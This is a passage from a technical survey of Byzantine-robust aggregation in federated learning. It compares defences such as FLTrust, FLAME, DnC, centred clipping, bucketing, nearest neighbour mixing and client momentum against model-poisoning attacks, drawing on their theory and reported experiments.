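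Heterogeneous data cause another problem for FLTrust, because an honest client whose update is at right angles to the server's gets a score of zero and has no influence on the aggregate. Rassou and Gonzalez tested FLTrust on wildlife photographs from three African reserves with very different landscapes. Its accuracy fell from 63.8% without an attack to 43.0% under the Trim attack.

Their remedy, FoggyTrust, divides the clients into groups with similar data, runs FLTrust within each group using a separate root dataset, and averages the groups' results. Under the Trim attack on the wildlife photographs, it reached 60.3% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it improved on FLTrust's accuracy by more than 50% under the Trim and Krum attacks. But plain averaging did best on the wildlife photographs in all three settings, including the two with an attack. They trained for only 200 rounds on that dataset, so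 the ranking is weak evidence.

FoggyTrust also needs more clean data. In the main experiments, each of ten groups had its own root dataset of 100 examples. When Rassou and Gonzalez split a single set of 100 among the groups, accuracy on MNIST without any attack dropped from 96.3% to 78.8%. The server also has to know which clients to group together. In the tests on standard image sets, the experimenters grouped clients by each client's most common label, which a real server could not do without learning something about the clients' data.

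The main objection to trusted references is that organisations that use federated learning often lack a representative clean dataset on the server. A hundred handwritten digits may be easy to buy or label, but with private messages or medical records, someone has to give up the data and someone has to check it.

FLTrust gives little or no weight to updates that disagree strongly with the server's. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, bend such updates towards the reference instead. Let $r$ be the reference direction. Their method, DRAG, computes a degree of divergence for each client,

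$$\lambda_i = c_0\left(1 - \frac{\langle g_i, r\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}\right), \qquad 0 \le c_0 \le 1,$$

and replaces the update with

$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,g_i + \lambda_i\,\frac{\lVert g_i\rVert}{\lVert r\rVert}\,r .$$

With $c_0 = 1/2$, an update at right angles to $r$ becomes an equal mixture of itself and the reference, and one that points directly opposite to $r$ is reversed. In DRAG, the reference is a running average of past global updates, and clients correct their own updates, which a malicious client would not do. BR-DRAG, the version for hostile settings, takes its reference from a vetted root dataset on the server.

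Xiao and colleagues claim a convergence proof for non-convex losses, heterogeneous data and clients that take part only in some rounds. They say BR-DRAG converges as fast as the best methods do without attackers and relaxes the usual limit on the share of malicious clients. They also report better results than FLTrust and the geometric median on EMNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. BR-DRAG's gentler treatment of updates should help honest clients with unusual data, but it also helps attackers, because a malicious update at right angles to the reference keeps half its content, whereas FLTrust would discard it.

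Could the server make its own reference data? Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, in *SD-CSFL*, use an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to produce stylised pictures of each class. (These are synthetic data, unlike the synthetic updates that FoundationFL adds.) In each round the server runs every client's model on these pictures and measures how uncertain its predictions are. If client $i$'s model assigns probability $P_{jk}$ to class $k$ for picture $j$, the client's score over $M$ pictures is the average entropy

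$$s_i = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{k} P_{jk}\log P_{jk}.$$

A model that is confident about every picture scores close to zero, and one that spreads its probability across many classes scores high. The server chooses a share $q$, drops the clients with the lowest $q/2$ and the highest $q/2$ of the scores, and averages the remaining clients' models. Dropped clients do not receive the next global model, or they receive a slightly noisy copy so that attackers can't tell they have been flagged.

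Alharbi and colleagues claim a guarantee against false alarms that holds for any distribution of the scores. This follows largely from the use of percentiles, because the server drops a share $q$ of the clients in every round, whether or not there is an attack. The guarantee does not limit how many attackers remain in the average. In the hardest tests, 60% of the 30 clients were malicious, so some of them must remain unless $q$ is at least 0.6.

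On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of 525 bird species, Alharbi and colleagues report up to 35% higher detection of manipulated updates than other defences and an 80% reduction in the success of backdoors. Computing the scores with real CIFAR-10 images worked only slightly better than using generated ones. The method used 14,523 generated images for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for the birds. Both tasks involve everyday photographs, which a public generator can imitate, but a group of banks that wants to detect fraud has no such generator.

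### Memory of earlier rounds

A server that lacks clean data still has its own history. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi used it in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021), which introduced centred clipping. The server starts from the result of the previous round, $v_0$, and shortens any update that lies further than a radius $\tau$ from it:

$$v_{k+1} = v_k + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(g_i - v_k)\,\min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert g_i - v_k\rVert}\right).$$

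One such step may be enough, or the server can repeat it. A malicious vector moves the result by at most $\tau/n$ per step, however long the vector is. In the five-client example, with $v_0 = (1, 1)$ and $\tau = 0.5$, one step gives about (1.09, 1.05), whether the malicious client sends (3, 3) or (300, 300).

The attacker is still pulling, however. If the server repeats the step, the result settles 0.125 away from the honest mean, because the four honest clients have to balance a constant pull of 0.5. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, study this bias. They show that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of the distance up to $\tau$ and in proportion to the distance beyond it. They then replace it with a loss that stops growing:

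$$\phi(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\min(x^2, \tau^2).$$

The server looks for the point $v$ that minimises $\sum_i \phi(\lVert g_i - v\rVert)$. In each step it moves its estimate towards the updates within the radius and ignores those outside. In the example, the malicious update no longer has any influence, and the estimate converges to the mean of the honest updates.

The right radius depends on the mean and variance of the honest updates, which are unavailable to the server. Wang and colleagues estimate the mean with the coordinate-wise median and the variance with the median absolute deviation, so the new rule depends on an existing one. On MNIST, the estimated radius did about as well as the true one.

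The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy, in per cent, over six attacks. The clients held moderately heterogeneous data and sent momentums instead of plain gradients. Krum was tested in a modified form.

| Rule | MNIST, 5 of 20 malicious | MNIST, 7 of 20 malicious | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 87.9 | 31.7 | 46.8 |
| Median | 88.1 | 57.8 | 51.2 |
| Krum | 12.6 | 65.0 | 39.9 |
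| Geometric median | 21.6 | 9.5 | 53.3 |
| Huber loss | 9.8 | 9.8 | 42.2 |
| Truncated quadratic | 95.0 | 91.5 | 68.2 |

These large differences come mostly from attacks that suit the new rule. One of the six attacks reverses the honest average, and Wang and colleagues deliberately enlarged the reversed average until the malicious updates were longer than the honest ones. A rule that ignores distant updates easily handles such malicious updates. *A Little Is Enough* instead hides malicious updates among the honest ones. Under that attack, with seven malicious clients on MNIST, the truncated quadratic reached 91.5%, the trimmed mean 91.2% and the Huber loss 94.3%.

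The standard rules also improved considerably when preceded by a mixing step. With this step, they kept high accuracy on moderately heterogeneous MNIST data under the enlarged attack, even with nine of the 20 clients malicious. The truncated quadratic still outperformed them and was more robust to very heterogeneous data.

Its theoretical advantage is harder to find. Let $\alpha = f/n$. Wang and colleagues prove that the truncated quadratic is $(f, \kappa)$-robust with

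$$\kappa = \frac{4\alpha}{1 - 2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}},$$

and they prove the same value for centred clipping. With 20% malicious clients, $\kappa$ is 4. Their table of known bounds gives about 7.1 for the median and 8 for Krum, but only 2.7 for the trimmed mean. The best possible value is 0.33. All of these are upper bounds, so the actual errors may rank differently, but the proofs give no reason to prefer the new rule to the trimmed mean at that share of attackers.

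The bias of centred clipping also seems less serious when compared with the best possible guarantee. When attackers are few enough and all push in the same direction, Wang and colleagues find a squared error of $\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ times the honest variance. This factor equals $f/(n-2f)$, the best possible $\kappa$, so no rule can guarantee a smaller multiple against every attack. The truncated quadratic avoids this error only when the malicious updates fall outside the radius. A malicious update just inside the radius shifts the result as much as a clipped one does under centred clipping.

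### The geometry of whole updates

Rules based on geometry check the updates for patterns that honest training would be unlikely to produce. They don't need clean data or a guess at where the average should be.

FoolsGold, by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, assumes that fake clients under one attacker's control resemble one another more than honest clients do. The server adds up each client's past updates into a vector $h_i$ and gives the client a weight that starts from

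$$w_i = 1 - \max_{j \ne i} \frac{\langle h_i, h_j\rangle}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert},$$

with some further adjustments to spare honest clients. Krum favours updates with close neighbours, and FoolsGold penalises them. Each is right in some federations. FoolsGold suits heterogeneous data, where honest clients differ, and is risky with IID data, where they are all alike.

Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME (2022) mainly against backdoors. It has three steps:

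1. The server compares the directions of the clients' models and groups them with a clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN. It keeps only the cluster $B$ that contains more than half of the clients.
2. It computes the median length $S$ of all updates and shortens any longer update to $S$.
3. It averages the remaining updates and adds random noise in proportion to $S$, to blur whatever small backdoor has survived.

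With $\xi$ for the noise, the result is

$$\mathrm{FLAME} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) g_i + \xi .$$

Clustering removes updates that point in an unusual direction, and clipping limits those that are unusually long. To stay in the majority cluster, an attacker has to send a fairly ordinary update, and its effect has to persist despite the noise. The noise also interferes with honest training, and clustering may exclude honest clients with unusual data.

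DnC, short for divide-and-conquer, comes from the same 2021 work by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that introduced Min-Max and Min-Sum. It is a spectral filter, which means that it looks for the direction in which the updates vary most. The server picks a random subset of the parameters, subtracts the average update $\bar g$, and finds the unit vector $u$ that maximises $\sum_i \langle g_i - \bar g, u\rangle^2$. Each client's score is its share of that sum,

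$$s_i = \langle g_i - \bar g, u\rangle^2 .$$

The server discards the clients with the highest scores, repeats the procedure with other random subsets, and averages the clients that survive every time.

This works because malicious clients usually push in the same direction. For example, with 20 malicious clients among 100, the attack in *A Little Is Enough* shifts their updates by 0.74 standard deviations in each parameter. This shift is too small for the median to detect in any one parameter, but across all $d$ parameters it produces a variance of about $0.09d\sigma^2$ along a single direction. Independent honest noise produces only about $0.01d\sigma^2$ along its strongest direction, a ninth as much.

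The same idea addresses the objection about dimension. The error of filters from robust statistics depends on the variance in the single direction where it is largest, whereas the bounds for coordinate-wise rules depend on the variance summed over all parameters. With 100 clients and independent noise, the largest variance in any direction is only about a hundredth of that sum.

Such filters require a lot of computation on a large network, so practical versions process the parameters in blocks. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) presents an attack on this shortcut. If an attacker can cause an error of size $e$ in each of $b$ blocks, the total error is $e\sqrt{b}$, so the error again depends on the dimension. Heterogeneity is a problem here too. Honest hospitals that treat the same rare disease will also deviate in a common direction,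 and a spectral filter may well remove them first.

Shome and Eiers (2026), in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, look for patterns in an unexpected place. Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, and compression loses some detail. In their method, CRAFT, the server compresses and decompresses each update it has received and records five numbers:

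- the relative distortion
- the cosine similarity between the original and the result
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of values near zero
- the compression ratio

CRAFT takes a coordinate-wise median in which clients whose numbers lie far from those of the majority get less weight. With IID data and 9 of 25 clients malicious, it had the best accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack. An existing rule did better in the other 11, but by at most 1.7 percentage points. One could equally describe CRAFT as a way of strengthening the median, so the distinction between new rules and strengthened standard ones has become blurred.

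### New rules under new attacks

Most of these rules did well against the attacks their creators tested. Two papers at the 2026 AAAI conference describe attacks designed to bypass them.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning with A Pill*, observe that some of a network's parameters matter much more than others. Existing attacks change all parameters, which makes the malicious update easier to detect. Their method confines an existing attack to a very small part of the network, the "pill", and makes the rest of the update resemble an honest one. It works with several older attacks, and the experiments test it with four.

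On Fashion-MNIST, with 50 clients of whom 20% were malicious, the pill increased the error in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and rule, by 27 percentage points on average with IID data and 28 with non-IID data. With 10% malicious clients, the average increase was about 14 points. Malicious updates scored as normal as honest ones on Multi-Krum's distance test, and sometimes more normal. Against plain averaging, which has no defence to evade, hiding made a simple attack that reverses the updates less effective, and the error fell from 94% to 67%.

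Zhao, Shi and colleagues, in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, describe every defence as a boundary between updates that the server accepts and updates that it rejects or weakens. Their attack sends updates that the server accepts but that are biased in the same direction over many rounds. They simulated 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, with a tenth taking part in each round. They say only that the attacker controlled fewer than half of the clients, so their error rates are hard to compare with those of other studies.

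The table shows each rule's highest error (%) on CIFAR-10 in each group of attacks. The first three columns of figures come from Guo and colleagues, with 30 clients, 20% of them malicious, and IID data. The last two come from Zhao and colleagues. A dash means the rule was not part of that test.

| Rule | No attack | Four older attacks | The same four with a pill | Six older attacks | Boundary-adaptive attack |
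|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 48 | 89 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Trimmed mean | 45 | 51 | 69 | 74 | 90 |
| Median | 55 | 62 | 80 | 78 | 84 |
| Multi-Krum | 50 | 58 | 92 | 90 | 46 |
| FLTrust | 48 | 54 | 89 | – | – |
| FLDetector | 49 | 80 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| FoolsGold | – | – | – | 27 | 90 |
| DnC | 44 | 51 | 54 | 57 | 85 |
| FLAME | 49 | 52 | 87 | 77 | 18 |

These figures don't clearly support either side of the dispute. The trimmed mean did better under the pill than FLTrust and FLAME, which are newer and far more complicated. But under the boundary-adaptive attack it did no better than random guessing, while FLAME was barely affected. FoolsGold had the best record in the table against the six older attacks, then failed completely.

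Guo and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their method gets past all nine rules they tested on CIFAR-10, because DnC's error rose by at most ten points in these tests. However, DnC's error reached 85% under the other attack. FLAME resisted that other attack but not Guo and colleagues' method, and its error had already reached 77% under one of the six older attacks. RoseAgg, a 2024 rule that selects updates, also resisted the boundary-adaptive attack, with an error of 20%, although older attacks had pushed its error to 44%.

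Zhao and colleagues themselves suggest a defence in which the server adjusts its boundaries during training, so that an attacker can't keep its updates just inside a fixed one, but they have not tested it. Guo and colleagues built a defence with full knowledge of their own pill attack, using both distances and angles, and report that the defence failed to stop it. They conclude that servers need to examine updates in finer detail, parameter by parameter or layer by layer.

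Shome and Eiers argue more generally that an attack too weak to leave a visible trace in the update should also be too weak to do much harm. This is plausible for a single round but much less convincing over thousands of rounds, because small biases accumulate.

The other general reply is that a proof covers every attack, including those not yet invented. Wang and colleagues describe the truncated quadratic as order-optimal, meaning its final error grows with $\alpha G^2$, as the unavoidable error does, but the constants differ greatly. With 20% malicious clients, their theorem guarantees an average squared gradient of at most $144G^2$ after long training, while the lower bound they cite is $0.05G^2$. An attack could therefore do nearly 3,000 times the unavoidable damage without contradicting the theorem. The same theorem gives a tighter guarantee of $96G^2$ for the trimmed mean.

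## Mixing client updates and using momentum before a standard aggregator

The median, Krum and the geometric median fail on heterogeneous data because they return a typical update, and no update is typical of all clients. A server can keep these rules but change their inputs. If it first averages the updates in groups, each input represents several clients, so the inputs are more alike. If clients also send running averages of their past gradients, small biases that persist over many rounds become easier to detect. With both steps, the standard rules provably reach the best possible order of error. But the proven bounds are loose and guarantee very little at the shares of attackers used in most experiments.

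### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the simplest way to mix updates. In every round the server shuffles the $n$ updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket, and passes the averages to an existing aggregator. With a random permutation $\pi$, bucket $i$ gives

$$y_i = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=(i-1)s+1}^{is} g_{\pi(k)} .$$

In the earlier example, honest clients split almost evenly between −1 and +1, and the median is −1. With 51 clients at −1, 50 at +1 and buckets of two, about half of the buckets contain one client of each kind and average to 0. Roughly a quarter average to −1 and a quarter to +1, so the median of the bucket averages is 0.

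Averaging $s$ independent values divides their variance by $s$, and Karimireddy and colleagues prove a matching bound for buckets without attackers. But a single malicious client contaminates its whole bucket. With $n = 100$, $f = 20$ and $s = 2$, there are 50 buckets, and 20 of them are contaminated if no two attackers share one. The share of bad inputs then doubles from 20% to 40%. Buckets of three would leave only 34 averages, and the 20 attackers could contaminate most of them. The proof for Krum requires the contaminated share to stay below a quarter, so it does not allow any mixing when 20% of clients are malicious.

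Bucketing can even make the median worse. In the earlier example of the Trim attack, with 20 malicious clients among 100, the median shifts by $0.32\sigma$ without bucketing. Buckets of two narrow the honest spread to $0.71\sigma$, but on average about 18 of the 50 buckets contain a malicious update, and the median shifts by about $0.55\sigma$. Bucketing helps when the honest values fall into separate groups or have a long tail on one side, because the median then differs from the mean even without an attacker.

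The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on non-IID MNIST data with buckets of two. In the mimic attack, five of the 25 clients were malicious, and all five copied the same honest client.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.75 | 98.74 | 92.73 | 92.67 |
| Krum | 89.90 | 93.27 | 37.33 | 53.15 |
| Median | 80.36 | 95.59 | 64.27 | 78.60 |
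| Geometric median | 82.60 | 97.34 | 78.93 | 91.17 |

The geometric median nearly catches up with the plain average, while Krum remains far behind under the mimic attack. Larger buckets sped up training in a test with 53 clients, but Karimireddy and colleagues found buckets of two good enough. In practice, they recommend trying a newer rule, centred clipping, first, and using the geometric median with bucketing and momentum when a suitable clipping radius is hard to find.

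### Measuring robustness

How much a rule stands to gain from mixing depends on its error without it, which $\kappa$ measures. The full definition of $(f, \kappa)$-robustness by Allouah and colleagues requires that, for all possible updates and every set $S$ of $n-f$ clients with mean update $\bar g_S$,

$$\lVert \mathrm{Agg}(g_1, \dots, g_n) - \bar g_S \rVert^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert g_i - \bar g_S\rVert^2 .$$

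The inequality has to hold for every $S$ because the server does not know which clients are honest.

This requirement also explains the smallest possible value of $\kappa$. Suppose that 80 of 100 clients send 0 and 20 send 1. If the 80 are honest, their variance is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly 0. But the honest clients might instead be the 20 that sent 1 and 60 of those that sent 0. Their mean is then 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875, so the squared error of outputting 0 is 0.0625, a third of the variance. In general, this ratio is $r = f/(n-2f)$.

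The next table gives the coefficients for $n = 100$ and $f = 20$, where $r = 1/3$. The first two columns of results leave out constant factors, but the last column includes them.

| Rule | Formula | Value | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $r(1+r)$ | 0.44 | 2.7 |
| Krum | $1+r$ | 1.33 | 8.0 |
| Median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.78 | 7.1 |
| Geometric median | $(1+r)^2$ | 1.78 | 7.1 |
| Best possible | $r$ | 0.33 | – |

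As the share of attackers falls, the trimmed mean's coefficient goes to zero at the same rate as the lower bound. The coefficient is therefore of optimal order, as long as the share of attackers stays clearly below one half. Under this measure, a new rule can improve on the trimmed mean only by a constant factor.

Bareilles and colleagues study how tight such bounds are. They define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest $\kappa$ for which a rule is robust, and derive upper and lower bounds on it. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, Krum's $\kappa^*$ is between 1.6 and 7.8. For Multi-Krum, which here averages the $n-f$ updates with the best scores, it is between 1.3 and 4.4. This supports the common preference for Multi-Krum, although the ranges overlap.

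They also object to Allouah and colleagues calling their own analysis tight. But that claim was about the order of magnitude, and the new upper bound for Krum is only slightly lower than the old one. The order of magnitude for Multi-Krum is still unclear, because its upper bound approaches 1 and its lower bound approaches 0 as attackers become rare. The exact coefficients of the trimmed mean, the median and the geometric median are also unknown.

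### From one round to a trained model

A bound on the error in each round also limits the error of the final model. Allouah and colleagues first consider clients that compute their gradients on all their data. They assume that the honest clients' mean loss $\mathcal{L}$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves. The server takes $T$ steps of size $1/L$ and returns the model $\hat\theta$ at which the aggregate was shortest. If the aggregator is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, then

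$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat\theta)\rVert^2 \le 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(\mathcal{L}(\theta^0) - \mathcal{L}^*)}{T},$$

where $G^2$ bounds the heterogeneity of the honest gradients and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss.

The proof uses smoothness to show that, in each training step, the squared gradient is at most the squared aggregation error plus $2L$ times the fall in the loss. The first term is at most $\kappa G^2$ by definition. Over $T$ steps, the loss can fall by at most the initial gap $\mathcal{L}(\theta^0) - \mathcal{L}^*$, so the average fall per step shrinks as $1/T$. The bound has a factor of 4 in front of $\kappa G^2$ because the server has to choose the final model by its aggregates, which are inaccurate.

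With more training the second term vanishes and the first remains. No algorithm can avoid such an error, as another example with 100 clients shows. Let 80 clients have the loss $\frac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ and 20 have the loss $\frac12\lVert\theta - z\rVert^2$ for some point $z$. The best model is 0 if the 80 are the honest clients, and $z/4$ if the honest clients are the 20 and 60 of the 80. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so the safest choice is halfway, at $z/8$, where the squared gradient is about $0.083G^2$ in either case. In general the lower bound is $\frac14 \cdot \frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$, which is of the order of $(f/n)G^2$ unless attackers are close to half of the clients.

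Although the trimmed mean is of optimal order, its guarantee in the same setting is $10.7G^2$, almost 130 times the floor.

### Nearest neighbour mixing

Nearest neighbour mixing (NNM), introduced by Allouah and colleagues, groups updates by similarity instead of at random:

1. For each client $i$, the server sorts all $n$ updates by their distance from $g_i$, beginning with $g_i$ itself.
2. It averages the $n-f$ nearest ones into a mixed update $y_i$.
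3. It applies a standard aggregator to $y_1, \dots, y_n$.

NNM still gives the aggregator $n$ inputs, so unlike bucketing, it does not increase the share that comes from malicious clients. It needs all pairwise distances, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

In the five-client example from the first section, the honest updates are (1, 1), (1.2, 1.2), (0.8, 0.8) and (1.1, 0.9), and the malicious one is (3, 3). With $f = 1$, the server replaces each update with the average of the four updates nearest to it, including itself. For each honest client, these are the four honest updates, so its mixed update is the honest mean, (1.025, 0.975). The malicious client's mixed update is (1.575, 1.525). The median of the five mixed updates is the honest mean, whereas the median without mixing was (1.1, 1.0).

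This example favours NNM because the malicious update lies far from the others. Suppose instead that four honest clients send 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, where the client sending 1 has unusual data, and that the attacker sends −0.1. The mixed updates of the first three honest clients now include the attacker's value and leave out the 1. All three equal 0.05, and so does the median after mixing. The plain median, 0.1, is closer to the honest mean of 0.325.

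With no attackers and $f = 0$, NNM replaces every update with the average of all the updates, so any sensible aggregator returns the plain average. A cautious server will usually set $f$ higher. For the 101 clients that send −1 or +1, a server that allows for 20 attackers gets mixed updates of about −0.26 and +0.23, with a median of −0.26. This is much better than the median of −1 without mixing, but bucketing did better here.

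The advantage of NNM over bucketing is that its guarantee holds in every round. Bucketing reduces variance only on average over the random shuffles, and a shuffle that happens to group similar clients together achieves nothing. Allouah and colleagues argue that such rounds give the attackers their best opportunity. For NNM, they prove that the variance of the honest clients' mixed updates, plus the squared distance by which mixing moves their mean, is at most

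$$\frac{8f}{n-f}$$

times the original variance. It follows that if a rule is $(f, \kappa)$-robust, then the same rule after NNM is $(f, \kappa')$-robust with

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}\,(\kappa + 1).$$

As long as $\kappa$ stays bounded, $\kappa'$ shrinks in proportion to $f/n$. With NNM, Krum, the median and the geometric median therefore achieve the optimal order, which the trimmed mean already achieves without it. By this measure, reaching the optimal order does not require a new aggregation rule.

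The constants are less favourable. With one attacker among 100 clients, NNM lowers the median's bound from 4.1 to 0.41. With 20 attackers, $8f/(n-f)$ equals 2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the variance falls, and the median's bound rises from 7.1 to 16. NNM stops lowering the median's bound when the share of malicious clients reaches just under 10%. It raises the trimmed mean's bound at every share of attackers. These are only upper bounds, so the actual errors may well be lower with mixing. Allouah and colleagues note that NNM improves the trimmed mean in experiments, and expect that an analysis of the average case could explain why.

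NNM also shares Krum's weakness to attacks that put the whole deviation into one parameter. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and honest updates have independent noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each. If 20 of 100 clients send the honest mean with one parameter changed by $990\sigma$, their updates are slightly closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another, so every group of 80 neighbours includes all 20 of them. Every mixed update is then off by about $250\sigma$ in that parameter, and no aggregator can repair it. The plain median would have limited the shift to $0.32\sigma$. The total error stays within NNM's bound, but that bound adds up the variance of all parameters, so it allows a large error in a single important one.

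### Experiments with mixing

Allouah and colleagues compared NNM and bucketing on extremely heterogeneous MNIST data, with 17 clients, four of them malicious. There were five attacks:

- *A Little Is Enough*, which hides a small shift among the honest updates
- Fall of Empires, in which malicious clients send the honest average with its direction reversed
- sign flipping, in which they reverse their own updates
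- mislabelled training data
- the mimic attack

They optimised the strength of the first two attacks. All clients sent momentums, even in the tests without mixing. The table gives each rule's lowest accuracy over the five attacks, in per cent. Training without an attack reached 98.03% accuracy.

| Rule | No mixing | Bucketing | NNM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.19 | 36.10 | 70.07 |
| Trimmed mean | 27.45 | 42.80 | 79.04 |
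| Median | 19.48 | 42.80 | 75.20 |
| Geometric median | 57.86 | 39.83 | 75.27 |

NNM had the best worst-case accuracy with every rule. Krum gained the most, about 60 percentage points, but the trimmed mean's improvement is more surprising. NNM raised the trimmed mean's accuracy from 37% to 95% under mislabelling and from 27% to 85% under sign flipping. The theory would not have predicted this, because the trimmed mean was already of optimal order and $8f/(n-f)$ is about 2.5 with four attackers among 17 clients.

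The geometric median is an exception to the general pattern. Without mixing, it reached 92% under *A Little Is Enough*, against 81% with NNM and 40% with bucketing. The harm from bucketing fits the calculation for the Trim attack, in which the damage from contaminated buckets outweighs the benefit of lower variance. With 17 clients in buckets of two, four of the nine averages can be contaminated. The trimmed mean then discards four values at each end and keeps only the middle one, which is why its results with bucketing are identical to the median's.

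Karimireddy and colleagues had found that bucketing improved almost every rule under almost every attack, including a version of *A Little Is Enough*. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Karimireddy and colleagues used five attackers among 25 clients, who could contaminate at most five of 13 buckets, while Allouah and colleagues used optimised attacks. Each group also found that its own method worked well.

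The MNIST figures are each model's highest accuracy across the 800 training steps. A server without clean test data could not identify that step, so a deployed system might do worse. Some results also varied widely across the five runs. For instance, the median with bucketing had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points under the Fall of Empires attack.

On CIFAR-10, with moderately heterogeneous data and two malicious clients among 17, NNM clearly did best under the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Both the median and the geometric median with bucketing ended close to 10% accuracy, which is random guessing. When the data were nearly IID, the geometric median with bucketing barely reached 30%. Under the other four attacks, which were much weaker, all methods trained successfully, and the main difference was that NNM trained faster. Its advantage on CIFAR-10 therefore depends largely on one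 attack.

Allouah and colleagues also measured the aggregation error during training, relative to the spread of the honest clients' momentums. This error was consistently lower with NNM than with bucketing, which supports their explanation for the difference in accuracy.

### Splitting and clipping updates

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (2023) addresses the deviation hidden in one parameter with GAS, in which the server splits every update into shorter pieces and runs a standard aggregator on each set of corresponding pieces. It then scores each client by how far its pieces lie from the results and averages the updates of the $n-f$ clients with the lowest scores. The server therefore uses the aggregator's output to detect suspicious clients rather than to update the model directly.

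The shorter the piece, the less an attacker can change one parameter without noticeably affecting distances. The limit is about $32\sigma$ in a piece of 1,000 parameters, compared with about $1{,}000\sigma$ in a whole update of a million.

On the ImageNet-12 photographs, GAS raised the median's lowest accuracy over six tests from 43.6% to 59.3%, and the geometric median's from 49.5% to 59.4%. It also helped DnC, one of the newer rules, whose accuracy fell to 5.6% in one test without GAS but never below 63.0% with it. Preparing the inputs evidently helps new rules as well as old ones.

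Clipping updates to a fixed maximum length, which seems an even simpler precaution, destroys $(f, \kappa)$-robustness whichever aggregator follows, as *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) proves. If all honest clients send the same update, their variance is zero, so a robust rule must return that update exactly. But if the update is longer than the limit, the server has already shortened it before aggregation.

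The paper's own method, adaptive robust clipping (ARC), sets the limit from the updates themselves. The server takes the

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{2f}{n}(n-f) \right\rfloor$$

longest updates and shortens them to the length of the next longest. With $n = 100$ and $f = 20$, it shortens 32 updates to the length of the 33rd. If all honest clients agree, the 33rd longest has the honest length, so their updates keep their size. On heterogeneous data, however, at least 12 of the 32 come from honest clients, whose updates may be long because their data are unusual.

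In the five-client example, $k$ is 1 and ARC shortens (3, 3) to (1.2, 1.2). The plain average improves from (1.42, 1.38) to (1.06, 1.02), but the median stays the same because the malicious values are still the largest or tied for largest. Clipping limits the damage from long vectors but does not change a short vector that points in a harmful direction.

### Momentum

Mixing uses only the updates of the current round, so it cannot reveal a bias that becomes visible only over many rounds. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this limitation applies to any method whose result would stay the same if clients swapped identities between rounds. Such methods include all the standard aggregators, bucketing and NNM when clients send plain gradients, and newer rules without memory, such as DnC.

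Let $\alpha = f/n$ be the malicious share and $\sigma^2$ the variance of each client's gradient due to random batches of data. Even on a strongly convex problem with curvature $\mu$, and with IID data, attackers can keep the loss of any such method above the minimum by the order of

$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long training lasts.

To see why, suppose each client sends a single number, and in every round about 20 of 100 clients send 1 and the rest send 0. If all clients are honest and each has a one-in-five chance of drawing a batch that gives 1, the true mean is 0.2. If the 1s come from 20 attackers who always send 1, the true mean is 0. The server can't distinguish these cases in a single round, but it can over many rounds, because the clients sending 1 change from round to round only in the first case.

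Momentum makes this difference visible. Each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends that:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

The average covers roughly the last $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds, or ten rounds when $\beta = 0.9$. If it covers enough rounds, all the momentums in the first case are close to 0.2, and so is their median. In the second case the honest momentums are 0, and so is the median. A malicious client can ignore the formula and send anything, but the honest momentums lie closer together than the raw gradients would, so it must send something closer to them to avoid standing out.

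The order of the two steps matters. If the server aggregates plain gradients first and then averages the results over time, the median in the first case is 0 in every round, so the average is also 0. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) likewise reports, citing earlier work, that momentum on the server does not serve the same purpose as momentum on the clients.

Momentum multiplies the variance of independent noise by $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, so the standard deviation falls from $\sigma$ to $0.23\sigma$ with $\beta = 0.9$ and to $0.07\sigma$ with $\beta = 0.99$. Momentum does not reduce a constant bias. A bias of $0.1\sigma$ is far too small to notice in the raw gradients, but with $\beta = 0.99$ it is larger than the noise left in honest clients' updates.

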